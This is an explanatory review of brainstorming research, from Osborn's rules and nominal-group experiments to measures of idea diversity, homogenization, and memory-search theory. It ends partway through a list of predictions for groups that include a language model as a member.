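# How adding an AI participant changes the diversity and quality of group ideation

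## What group ideation is and how its results are measured

In group ideation, several people produce ideas for a shared problem, before and while choosing among them. For example, four employees of a company that makes glass jars might spend half an hour suggesting new uses for the jars, such as candle holders, terrariums, screw organizers, coin banks, and phone amplifiers, and later pick two or three to develop. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have been trying to find out how using a language model changes the ideas of teams like this one. The answer depends a good deal on what they measure. A model can improve the typical idea while making the ideas of different people or teams more alike, and no single score measures both.

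### Osborn's method and how researchers test it

The best-known method of group ideation is brainstorming, which the advertising executive Alex Osborn began using at his agency, BBDO, in 1939. Challenger's *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm* reprints the four rules from Osborn's 1948 book *Your Creative Power*. Members hold back all criticism until the next day. They welcome wild ideas, since toning an idea down is easier than thinking one up. They aim for quantity, and they combine and improve each other's ideas. Osborn wanted a narrow problem and a group of five to ten people, both senior and junior. In one of his examples, ten people produced 87 ideas for the opening of a drugstore in 90 minutes, many of them useless by his own account.

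For the jar team, the ban on criticism means waiting until at least tomorrow to object that a candle might crack the glass. The rule about combining ideas lets them turn "terrarium" into "terrarium with a lamp in the lid".

Osborn also claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up about twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) quotes the claim in that form, but *Considering the rules of brainstorming in untrained idea generating groups* (Henningsen and Henningsen, 2022) gives the rest of the sentence, which makes an exception for people who suspend judgment while working alone. Diehl and Stroebe gave Osborn's rules to the people who worked alone as well as to the groups, so Osborn's claim, read literally, did not predict that the groups would come up with more ideas.

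To make the comparison fair, researchers compare a real group, whose members talk to each other, with a nominal group of the same size, whose members work alone. The experimenter pools the nominal group's lists and removes duplicates. Suppose four employees each write six uses for a jar, for a total of 24. If three of them wrote "candle holder" and two wrote "coin bank", the experimenter removes three duplicates and the nominal group scores 21. This is the number to expect from four people if talking neither helped nor hurt them. Taylor, Berry and Block introduced the comparison in 1958, and most experiments since then have found that real groups produce fewer ideas than nominal ones, the opposite of what Osborn's claim suggests.

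The score also depends on what the experimenter counts as a duplicate. Henningsen and Henningsen asked participants for new uses for a typewriter and counted any slight variation as a new idea, because building on another person's idea often produces such variations. "Helmet" and "football helmet" therefore scored two. A stricter coder would have counted them as one idea, and might have reached a different conclusion about how much building on others' ideas helps.

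### The parts a language model can play

A language model is a computer program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, each time based on what it has already written and on the prompt, which is the text a user gives it.

One of the four employees might consult the model privately before the meeting and bring the ideas she likes. The model is then an AI assistant, and her colleagues may not know it contributed to her list. The company might instead give everyone a list of uses written by a model. Nobody converses with the model in this case, and it serves only as a source of examples. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this sort with the Alternate Uses Test, a standard task in which people look for unusual uses for an everyday object.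 Some participants saw seven uses generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Others saw seven strategies for finding their own uses, so for them the model worked more like a coach.

A model can also take part in the discussion itself, posting to the shared board or group chat as an AI member. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025) describes a system built for this purpose, with several AI members. The prompt for one describes a facilitator who notices when the group drifts, and the prompt for another describes an ethics adviser who slows the conversation down and raises long-term concerns. The adviser's role is close to that of an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view without necessarily holding the opposite one. Psychologists distinguish this from authentic dissent, which comes from someone who does hold the minority view.

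Researchers disagree about which of these roles suits a model. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) recommends that people produce the ideas and that the model contribute its own only when they run out, get stuck on one design or stay silent for long. It recommends a larger role for the model as a facilitator or as an expert who checks facts.

The AI's role in the group determines who sees its ideas and whether they know that others have seen them too. If all four employees privately type in the same question, they will probably get similar answers. Lennart Meincke, who studies idea generation with these models, explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* that answers to the same prompt come from the same underlying distribution. Four people could then arrive at the meeting with the same terrarium idea, each thinking that only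 they had found it. If the model had posted the terrarium once on a shared board, the group would have known it was one idea.

### Counting and rating ideas

Fluency is the number of ideas a person or group produces in a given time. Originality is how unusual a single idea is. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it, counting how many other participants had the same idea, or using software that imitates human raters. Kumar and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings from a five-point scale, and its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.81.

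Quality is harder to measure, partly because ratings can be combined in several ways. Say that judges rate the ideas of two jar teams from 1 to 5. Team A's six ideas get 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5, and team B's three ideas each get a 4. Team A has the higher total (15 against 12) and the best single idea. Team B has the higher average (4 against 2.5) and more ideas rated 4 or better. Diehl and Stroebe reviewed the older experiments and found that real groups always scored lower than nominal groups on total quality, while the other measures showed no consistent pattern. They distrusted totals, because a sum of ratings grows with the number of ideas, and preferred to count good ideas. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a correlation of 0.893 between the number and the quality of ideas in 69 groups as support for Osborn. That correlation is weaker evidence if the quality score rises with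 every idea added.

For a company that will develop one product, the best idea may be the only one that counts. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that its quality depends on the average quality of the ideas, their number, the variance in their quality, and the group's ability to recognise a good one. Variance helps because a team can easily discard its bad ideas. Something that raises the average but reduces the variance could leave the best idea no better. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, therefore look at the top tenth of ideas as well as the average. They measure quality by purchase intent, which is how likely potential customers say they are to buy the product. This is closer to what a company cares about than a judge's impression of creativity.

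### Three ways to compute diversity

Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, so a single idea can't be diverse. Kumar and colleagues point out that a set can be diverse without containing anything creative. For example, keeping pencils in a jar, drinking from it and using it as a paperweight are quite different uses, but all of them are dull. A team could also produce three startling ideas that have little diversity because they are all musical instruments.

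The simplest measure sorts ideas into categories and counts the categories. A pool of candle holder, lantern, terrarium, herb planter, coin bank and phone speaker has six ideas in four categories: lighting, gardening, saving money and sound. Adding a night light would raise fluency, the number of ideas, to seven but leave the category count at four. Creativity researchers call the category count flexibility when they apply it to one person's list. The count depends on how someone draws up the categories, and if the categories are too broad, a pool can cover them all. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) had 28 categories for fitness products, and the ideas of 99 people covered every one, so the measure could not have detected a wider pool. They therefore also counted combinations of three labels: the area of fitness an idea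 concerns, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. A coaching subscription that tracks progress in cardio and a smart weight that tracks progress in strength share only the need, so together they cover five categories and two combinations.

A second measure, average pairwise semantic distance, needs no categories. Software turns each idea into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common, and the distance between the ideas is 1 minus that similarity. The diversity of a pool of *n* ideas is then the average distance over all its pairs, which Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, write as

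$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(z_i, z_j)\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of idea *i*. To see it at work, take just the candle holder, the lantern, the terrarium and the herb planter, with invented distances. The two lighting ideas are 0.1 apart, the two gardening ideas are 0.1 apart, and every lighting idea is 0.8 from every gardening idea. Of the six pairs, two have distance 0.1 and four have 0.8, which makes an average of 0.57. That looks like a varied pool, though it is really two ideas with a near-copy of each. Ibrahim and colleagues also report the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour, which here is 0.1 and gives the repetition away.

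Embeddings are also sensitive to wording. Deng and colleagues found that two people had both, in effect, proposed eating more fruit, but their phrasing differed enough to lower the similarity to 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, because the model described both in terms of sensors, tracking and a companion app. So the measure treated two phrasings of one idea as more diverse than two different products. When Deng and colleagues compared people with a model on both kinds of measure, the ranking was the same, but the gap was two to three times as large with embeddings. Findings about which pool of ideas is more diverse are therefore more reliable than findings about the size of the difference.

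The third measure is the share of ideas that occur only once. If the four employees write three uses each, and "candle holder" comes up three times, "terrarium" twice and seven other uses once, the share is 7 out of 12, or 58 percent. Knowledge at Wharton reports the most extreme figures for this measure, from a task of inventing a toy, where 6 percent of the ideas were unique with ChatGPT and 100 percent without it. But the share depends on the size of the pool. If a fifth employee writes "candle holder", one of the seven rare uses, and something new, seven of the 15 ideas occur only once, and the share drops to 47 percent although nobody has become less inventive. Comparisons therefore need pools of equal size, or repeated random draws of equal size from larger pools.

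### One person, one group, many groups

Researchers can use all three measures to compute the diversity of one person's list, one group's pool, or the combined pool of many groups. The choice of pool matters as much as the choice of measure. When diversity falls in a pool made by many people or groups, researchers call it homogenization.

The levels can move in opposite directions. Suppose three jar teams work without a model and three with one, and that they cover these categories:

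| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | lighting, storage, gardening | lighting, storage, gardening, sound |
| Team 2 | storage, sound, games | lighting, storage, gardening, sound |
| Team 3 | lighting, weather, cooking | lighting, storage, gardening, sound |
| Categories per team | 3 | 4 |
| Categories across the three teams | 7 | 4 |

Each team with a model has a broader pool of ideas than any team without one, but together the teams with a model cover little more than half as much as the teams without one. The model is therefore good for a manager who runs one team but a concern for someone who runs a contest among many. Narrow individual lists can also combine into a broader group pool, for example if the keen gardener lists only planters and the musician lists only instruments.

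*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) reports a pattern similar to the one in the table. People came up with ideas using ChatGPT on some problems and, on others, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". Each person covered about 27 percent more categories with ChatGPT than with the cards, and the individual lists were equally varied by semantic distance. However, different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, which a study of individual lists alone would have missed. The analysis covered only 33 people and the difference was modest (p = 0.038), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

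Diversity at one level also reveals little about diversity at another because the two are calculated from mostly different pairs of ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies the distance formula to 50 research ideas that a model generated from ten sets of papers, first within each set and then across the whole pool. Each set has five ideas and therefore 10 pairs, so only 100 of the pool's 1,225 pairs, or 8 percent, lie within a set. If the sets were teams, each team's ideas could become much more varied while the diversity of the whole pool barely changed or even fell.

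Both Anderson and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues report a "group level", but in each study the researchers pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone. Such a pool shows what many separate users of a model produce between them, but not what happens when people share a conversation and can take up, reject or improve on the model's suggestions. One reason to expect a difference, according to Anderson and colleagues, is that people can see their own lists and keep going until these look varied enough, but cannot see anyone else's. A team with a shared board can see its whole pool and notice repeated ideas, such as four terrariums, though it still cannot see other teams' boards.

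## Experiments on human brainstorming groups

Psychologists measured the benefits and drawbacks of group conversation long before a language model could take part. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block gave the same three problems to twelve groups of four men and to 48 men who worked alone. Everyone followed Osborn's rules. The experimenters then randomly sorted the 48 individuals into twelve nominal groups. Diehl and Stroebe report that the nominal groups came up with nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. They also had more ideas that nobody repeated, and they did better on three scores that weighted ideas by quality.

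A real group still produces more ideas than one person does, which may be part of the reason brainstorming looks productive. A manager who hears four employees list 11 uses for a jar, when any one of them would have listed six, sees a gain and doesn't know she could have had 21 by asking them separately. *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size* reports that Taylor, Berry and Block found that fluency rose in groups, but concluded that working together may channel people's thinking in similar directions and make their ideas less varied and less original. Their data don't fully support that conclusion, because a group with half as many ideas will usually have fewer rare ones, even if its thinking is no narrower.

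Diehl and Stroebe (1987) listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of only two people, found no difference. The participants were not always students. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person worked alone on some problems and in a group of four on other, comparable ones, and the nominal groups again did better.

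In 1991 Mullen, Johnson and Salas statistically combined the results of the experiments in a meta-analysis. Real groups did worse than nominal ones in both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. It was also greater when members of the nominal group worked alone rather than in each other's company. Mullen et al. called the lasting popularity of brainstorming "unequivocally and substantively misguided". Byron quotes this verdict in the *London Review of Education* and asks why everyone from village councils to large corporations still uses the method.

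The meta-analysts thought the pattern pointed much more to social causes, such as discomfort in front of an audience, than to procedural ones, such as waiting for a turn. Stroebe and Diehl objected that a meta-analysis could not settle the matter, because only a few experiments had varied the relevant conditions. They have a point, since some of the pattern fits the procedural explanation equally well: people wait longer for a turn in larger groups and don't have to wait at all when they write.

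### Why talking costs ideas

Researchers had three explanations for the loss. In free riding, members make less effort because they expect others to do the work. In evaluation apprehension, they hold back ideas for fear of what others will think, despite the rule against criticism. In production blocking, they lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe manipulated each cause in turn to see whether the gap between real and nominal groups would close.

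Earlier experiments gave good evidence that free riding happens. Harkins and Petty (1982) had people write uses for an object on cards and drop the cards into a common box, so nobody could tell who had written what. People wrote more when they believed that each member had a different object than when they believed that everyone had the same one, presumably because a shared object made their own effort seem dispensable. Bouchard (1972) found that groups produced more when members had to take turns and say "pass" if they had nothing to add, which made it obvious who was not contributing.

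To find out how much of the productivity loss in groups comes from free riding, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 schoolboys in Tübingen for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". The boys had 15 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Half of them expected the experimenters to compare each boy's output with that of another individual, and the other half expected a comparison of the pooled output of four. Only the boys who expected pooling could expect to free ride unnoticed. With individual assessment, real groups produced 32 ideas and nominal groups (four boys working alone, with their ideas combined) produced 84. With pooling, the figures were 24 and 65. Expecting pooling lowered output somewhat in both kinds of group, but real groups produced less than 40 percent as much as nominal groups under either form of assessment. Whether the boys worked alone or together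 accounted for 83 percent of the variance in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment they expected accounted for 8 percent.

A rater also scored these ideas for originality and feasibility. The average scores hardly differed between real and nominal groups, but the nominal groups had many more good ideas (13 versus 3 with individual assessment). Because the number of good ideas correlated strongly with the total number of ideas (0.82), Diehl and Stroebe decided that ratings weren't worth the effort and only counted ideas from then on. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that their best-known results don't measure how varied the ideas were.

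Diehl and Stroebe studied evaluation apprehension by having 36 psychology students brainstorm alone. They told some that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas, and others that psychology classes would watch a video of the session. Students told either of these things averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for the rest. Diehl and Stroebe had expected the prospect of an audience to matter only for controversial topics, such as how to reduce the number of guest workers, but it mattered just as much for improving television programmes.

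Fear of judgment can therefore make people hold back ideas, but that doesn't prove it does so in groups. If members of a real group already hold back because the others are listening, an outside judge should reduce their output only a little further, but should reduce the output of people working alone much more. Diehl and Stroebe tested this in their next experiment, with 64 students, by putting both real groups and lone workers under threat of judgment. The threat reduced output when students expected individual assessment and had little effect when they expected their ideas to be pooled. It tended to hurt lone workers more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Real groups averaged 41 ideas and nominal groups 82. Even the nominal groups under the most pressure, whose members expected judges, a camera and individual assessment, produced 66 ideas, while real groups produced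 no more than 53 in any condition. With only two groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of evaluation apprehension, but it is unlikely to have missed one large enough to explain this gap.

To test the remaining explanation, production blocking, Diehl and Stroebe added turn-taking to solitary work, because an experimenter can't remove it from a spoken conversation. They put students in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one for each member of the "group". When a student spoke, a sensor switched on that student's light in all four rooms. Some students could speak only when no light was on, and of these, some heard each other through earphones and some heard nothing. Others had the same lights but could ignore them. The experiment also included real groups and students who simply worked alone. All 60 students looked for ways to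 reduce unemployment in Germany, and each figure below is the average for four people.

| Condition | Had to wait for others | Heard others' ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group in one room | yes | yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | yes | yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, without earphones | yes | no | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | no | no | 103 |
| Ordinary solitary work | no | no | 106 |

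Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half, even for students who sat alone in a room without earphones and heard nobody. These students had no audience within the group and no conversation to distract them, yet they did no better than a real group. The contrast between waiting and not waiting accounted for 96 percent of the variance between the five conditions, and the differences among the three conditions with waiting were not significant. Everyone in this experiment expected individual assessment, so free riding may still add to the loss in an ordinary meeting. A later master's thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), reports a similar result for 171 students in groups of three. Outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect, and groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas.

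It is less clear why waiting does so much damage. The groups weren't short of time, since talk filled only 73 percent of the session. In the experiment with the schoolboys, groups had voiced more than 90 percent of their ideas after 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone waiting to speak stops developing new ones. They also suggested that a person alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the 15 minutes, while a group member can relax and let the others talk. According to *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), which reviews three decades of this work, later experiments showed that waiting interferes with thinking, in line with a model of how people search their memory for ideas.

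### Matching the others, and overrating the result

Paulus and Dzindolet proposed in 1993 that group members also adjust to each other's pace. They found that people who brainstormed together produced more similar numbers of ideas than people who worked alone and had their lists pooled. Group members seem to judge how many ideas are enough by how many the others produce, and to settle on a low number because blocking reduces everyone's output.

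Paulus and colleagues (1996), in *Social-Influence Processes in Computer Brainstorming*, had groups of four type ideas into computers for 20 minutes. Groups that exchanged information every five minutes about how many ideas they had produced came up with more ideas, while groups whose members had to say their ideas aloud as they typed came up with fewer. Both procedures made members think better of their performance, even though speaking aloud lowered it.

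In *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), 42 groups of three students suggested improvements to the teaching in their own psychology department. Nominal groups, whose members worked alone, averaged 57 ideas and real groups 27, yet both were equally satisfied with the number they had produced. Members of a real group never see the list they would have written separately, so they have no reason to be disappointed. In any experiment, with or without an AI, participants' satisfaction with a session is worth knowing about, but it is poor evidence about the ideas.

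### Writing, working alone first, and typing

If waiting is the main problem, letting people contribute at the same time should help. In brainwriting, members write their ideas down instead of saying them, and usually pass the sheets around so that others can read and extend them. Diehl and Stroebe cite an experiment by Street (1974) in which groups of three produced more when members wrote down their own ideas than when they dictated them to a recorder. They call this tentative support for the waiting explanation, which also fits the smaller losses that Mullen and his coauthors found with written contributions.

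Another remedy is to separate producing ideas from discussing them. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people first develop ideas alone and then meet to evaluate them. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich later tested a hybrid procedure of this sort against teams that worked together throughout. The hybrid teams generated more and better ideas, and they were better at telling which of their ideas were good. In the same experiment, teams that built on each other's ideas had no more ideas than other teams, and the ideas that built on earlier ones were no better than the rest, which counts against Osborn's rule about combining and improving ideas.

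In electronic brainstorming, members don't have to wait their turn, because they type their ideas into networked computers and can read what others have entered whenever they like. If the software hides names, they also have less reason to fear embarrassment. In *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992) ran two experiments, one with groups of two, four and six members and the other with groups of six and twelve. Every group brainstormed both aloud and by computer, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the two methods within the same group.

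Electronic groups beat spoken ones fairly easily, though. A harder test is whether they can beat a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone. In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* (1999), Dennis and Valacich argued that this depends on size. They called any benefit for small groups an illusion, because the members would do at least as well working as a nominal group. For large groups, they saw clear gains over both nominal groups and spoken brainstorming. Pinsonneault and colleagues took "large" to mean nine or more members. They replied in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that neither theory nor evidence was enough to establish an advantage over nominal groups even at that size.

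Later work mostly supports Dennis and Valacich. A meta-analysis by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula (2007) found that large electronic groups outperformed nominal groups, while small ones did worse. Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, pooled 21 published articles on spoken and electronic groups. They had already given their own view in the subtitle of an earlier chapter on the question, "More Heads are Better than One". On this evidence, the four employees of the jar company would produce no more ideas using a shared screen than working separately.

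One likely reason why size matters is duplication. Four people who work alone repeat each other a little, but twelve produce the obvious ideas many times, and the experimenter removes the copies. People who share a screen can see that someone has already entered "candle holder" and move on to something else. Other people's ideas may also prompt new ones, and a large group offers more of the unusual ideas that might do this best. *On the effectiveness of group brainstorming* (1993) tested this by showing people who worked alone a stream of rare ideas, a stream of common ideas or none at all, and found no sign that rare ideas were stimulating. A single null result is weak evidence, but it makes duplication seem the better explanation.

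### Staying close to other people's ideas

With a shared screen, people don't have to wait their turn, but they see everyone else's ideas. If the first employee suggests a candle holder, the second may think of a lantern and the third of a night light, and nobody considers gardening. Psychologists use the term fixation for this anchoring on ideas already seen. Kohn and Smith (2010) tested for it in three experiments in *Collaborative fixation*, and Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, gives the main results. Members of groups that exchanged ideas explored fewer domains. In a more controlled setting, people conformed to others' suggestions and their own ideas became less novel. The last experiment tested whether a break would reduce fixation. The findings were mixed, though a break could make a session more efficient.

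Fixation narrows the range of a group's ideas, whereas production blocking reduces their number, so the remedies for blocking may not help with fixation. Brainwriting and electronic brainstorming let people contribute without waiting, but they also show people one another's ideas, which can cause fixation. Working alone is the only remedy that addresses both problems, at least until the group meets.

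Narrowness can also be useful. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* recounts later experiments from which Stroebe and his colleagues concluded that people who explored a category of ideas deeply came up with more original ones. A candle holder and a lantern are obvious lighting ideas, but the tenth idea might be more original. A British Psychological Society summary of Kohn and Smith's work recommends that members interact if the goal is to explore a few categories in depth, preferably with a break and some time to work independently, and think alone first if the goal is variety. Interaction also seems to help people combine ideas. The British Psychological Society describes a 2011 experiment by Kohn, Paulus and Choi in which people who collaborated on common, unsurprising material combined it into ideas that raters thought would have more impact.

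People can also become fixated on ideas from a source outside the group. Dolan (2025), in *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate*, reports on a study in which people looked for alternative uses for everyday objects, with or without Google. Searching could help individuals list more uses, but it hindered the group's creativity. Anderson and colleagues found something similar with ChatGPT. Each person's list covered more categories, but different people's lists became more alike. This suggests that part of what researchers attribute to language models is a more general effect of many people consulting the same source.

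### Choosing among the ideas

Longer lists of ideas contain more good ones, but it is doubtful that people choose better ideas from them. Osborn valued quantity because he expected it to produce more good ideas and therefore a better final choice.

Rietzschel describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Putman and Paulus (2003) had members of three-person groups produce ideas either together or alone, then had each group meet to pick its five best. The groups whose members had worked alone picked more original ideas. Still, the ideas picked in both conditions were only 60 to 70 percent as original as the most original ideas on the groups' lists. Faure (2004) ran a similar experiment and found that groups whose members had worked alone had more original ideas to choose from but chose no better than groups that had worked together. In both experiments every group chose by discussion,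 so neither could show whether people choose better alone.

*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) challenged a literature that had judged groups only by the ideas they generated. In its experiment with the psychology department, real groups chose their four best ideas together, while members of nominal groups each chose four alone. The nominal groups had 13 good ideas on their lists, meaning ideas above average in both originality and feasibility, and the real groups had 4. But the ideas they chose were equally original and equally feasible. Neither kind of group chose ideas that were significantly better than the average of its own list, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. The correlation between the number of good ideas on a list and the originality of the chosen ones was 0.02. The real groups were nonetheless happier with their choices.

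The experiment also tested Osborn's advice to postpone judgment. Everyone knew from the start that they would both produce and choose ideas. Half of the groups did this as two separate tasks, and the other half as a single task with an hour for everything. The single-task groups still finished producing ideas before they began choosing. Yet real groups produced 0.8 ideas a minute with a single task and 1.3 with separate tasks. People who worked alone were, if anything, slightly faster with a single task. Combining the tasks seems to slow people down mainly when others are present.

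Rietzschel found that telling people what makes a good idea did not help them choose better. In his experiment, 55 students each worked alone for 15 minutes and then picked their single best idea. He told half of them that a good idea is both original and feasible. He also had some students mark the promising ideas first and others cross out the poor ones, hoping that crossing out would keep more ideas under consideration. Crossing out left 10 ideas, compared with 6 for marking, but neither procedure improved the final choice. The students were still fairly confident that they had picked their best idea.

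People may struggle to select good ideas because originality and feasibility conflict. Students considered feasibility equally important whether or not they were told about criteria, which suggests that people look for it anyway and treat originality as optional. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* also concludes that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, and Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2009), in *After the brainstorm*, conclude that good selection depends on using the right criteria. For a company, selecting well matters as much as avoiding the loss of ideas, because a tool that doubles the number of good ideas is worth little to a team that then picks at random.

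### What idea counts leave out

Many people have concluded from these experiments that brainstorming in groups isn't worthwhile. The Conference Board's *Why Group Brainstorming Is a Waste of Time*, for example, cites a review of more than 800 teams, which found that people tend to have more original ideas when they don't interact. The best-known reply is *Brainstorming groups in context* (Sutton and Hargadon, 1996), a study of the product design company IDEO, which depends on brainstorming. Sutton and Hargadon each spent six to eight hours a week there for more than a year, observing brainstorming sessions and design meetings, interviewing staff, following project teams, collecting company documents and running a survey.

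Sutton and Hargadon accept that people produce ideas less efficiently in meetings, but dispute that efficiency is the purpose of the meetings. They identify six benefits that IDEO got from its sessions. The sessions helped the company remember solutions from earlier designs, gave designers a variety of skills to practise, and encouraged an attitude that Sutton and Hargadon call wisdom, which means acting on what one knows while doubting it. The sessions also created a "status auction", in which designers competed for respect by showing their technical skill. They impressed the clients who attended, and they brought in income because IDEO could bill for the hours.

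The last two benefit IDEO's business and don't bear on the quality of the ideas. The others could affect ideas over months and across projects, which a 15-minute session with students can't capture. Evaluation apprehension makes students hold back in front of skilled colleagues, but in the status auction, the presence of such colleagues apparently made IDEO's designers try harder.

Sutton and Hargadon studied one firm, IDEO, whose designers were experts at group brainstorming, and did not compare it with a similar firm that collected ideas from people working alone. They can show that the sessions had these benefits for IDEO, but not that IDEO needed group brainstorming to get them. A weekly meeting to show each other prototypes might have spread knowledge and status just as well, and left the designers free to think of ideas alone.

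## What theory predicts when one member is a language model

Diehl and Stroebe's experiment with lights and microphones showed that groups lose about half their ideas when members have to wait for a turn, but it did not explain why a short wait has such a large effect. Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe later explained it in *How the group affects the mind* (2006) with a model of how people search their memories. Because the model treats other members' ideas simply as things a person hears or reads, it also yields predictions about groups in which some of those ideas come from a language model.

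### How people search memory for ideas

In Nijstad and Stroebe's model, SIAM ("search for ideas in associative memory"), a person repeatedly cycles through two stages. In the first, knowledge activation, an employee of the jar company forms a search cue in her working memory, the small amount of information she can keep in mind at once. The cue might combine the problem ("uses for a jar") with something she has just noticed, such as a dark corner of the room. It activates a cluster of related knowledge in her long-term memory, which the theory calls an image. *Theoretical exploration of task features that facilitate student sensemaking in physics* (2023), which applies SIAM to teaching, explains that her chance of reaching a particular image depends on how strongly she associates it with the cue. For example, most people probably think of storage first when they hear "jar".

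In the second stage, idea production, she connects the image to the problem. The lighting image quickly gives her a candle holder, a lantern and a night light. After a while she can't think of another idea, which Nijstad and Stroebe call a cognitive failure. After such failures she returns to the first stage to look for a new cue, and if new cues don't produce ideas either, she eventually stops. *A Cognitive Ideation Support Framework using IBM Watson Services* (2024), which bases a design for idea-generation software on SIAM, notes that the images overlap, so lighting may lead her to decoration without much searching.

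Ideas therefore come in trains of thought, and waiting can interrupt one or keep a new one from starting. *Production blocking and idea generation* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2003) reports three experiments that simulated waiting with individuals at computer terminals. Long delays between having an idea and entering it disrupted the organization of people's ideas, as SIAM predicts if an image fades while a person waits. Unpredictable delays reduced the range of categories people covered, probably because people who don't know when their turn will come have to keep watching for it, which leaves them less attention for finding a new cue.

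### When another member's idea helps

In SIAM, a colleague's idea acts as a cue. It helps a group member most when she has run out of ideas and it activates an image she would not soon have reached herself. The cue "terrarium" doesn't help her if she has already exhausted her gardening ideas, and if she is halfway through her lighting ideas, it may draw her away from the rest of them.

A made-up example shows how much the timing of suggestions matters. Suppose each image holds five ideas, each idea takes her 10 seconds, and finding a new image takes her 40 seconds. Alone, she produces five ideas every 90 seconds, or 50 in 15 minutes. Now suppose a colleague's suggestion gets her to a new image in 20 seconds. If a suggestion arrives each time she has used up an image's ideas, she produces five ideas every 70 seconds, or about 64 in 15 minutes. If one always arrives after her second idea and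 she follows it, she produces two ideas every 40 seconds, or 45 in total. She has then visited more than 20 images but taken only the most obvious ideas from each.

Cues also change what people think about without changing how many ideas they produce. Rietzschel had 93 students list ways to stay healthy, after some of them had answered questions about nutrition, hygiene or sports. Hygiene made up 11 percent of the ideas from students who had answered questions about hygiene, but only about 2 percent from students who had answered questions about politics or none at all. Questions about nutrition similarly raised the share of nutrition ideas from about 20 percent to 32 percent, and those ideas became somewhat more original. The total number of ideas and their overall originality did not change, so the effect of the questions would not have been visible from those two measures alone.

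Rietzschel also describes an experiment by Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002) in which people saw ideas while they brainstormed. People who saw ideas from a few categories listed as many ideas of their own as people who saw ideas from many categories, but they covered fewer categories and explored each more deeply.

If cues work this way, a partner who knows different things should be more useful than one who knows the same things. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* reports computer simulations of associative memory in which groups could reach ideas that individuals were less likely to reach, and it recommends groups with varied members. *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026) simulates people exchanging ideas, and the partners stimulate each other without a built-in rule that makes them do so. According to the theories it draws on, the most stimulating partner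 is one whose ideas overlap little with one's own. A language model's training text covers far more subjects than any colleague has read about, which should make the model an excellent source of cues, but thousands of other groups may be using the same model.

### Predictions for a group with an AI member

SIAM and the known causes of productivity loss lead to nine predictions. Several concern only the ideas the human members contribute, because a model that writes 30 ideas a minute will almost always raise the group's total.

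1. A model that posts text to a shared screen takes up nobody's speaking time. It should therefore cause no production blocking in a typed session, whereas a model that speaks in a meeting should reduce people's output in proportion to how long it talks. If people lose as many ideas in the typed session as in the spoken one, the cause is something other than blocking.

2. Because a model writes quickly, it will often post while people are in the middle of a train of thought, and a post that rescues one member may interrupt three others. The same AI ideas should do more good if each person can call them up when she runs dry than if they appear on everyone's screen at arbitrary moments. They should also work better a few at a time. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* cites a study in which groups produced more when members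 processed fewer ideas at once. If timing and batch size make no difference, SIAM is wrong about interruption.

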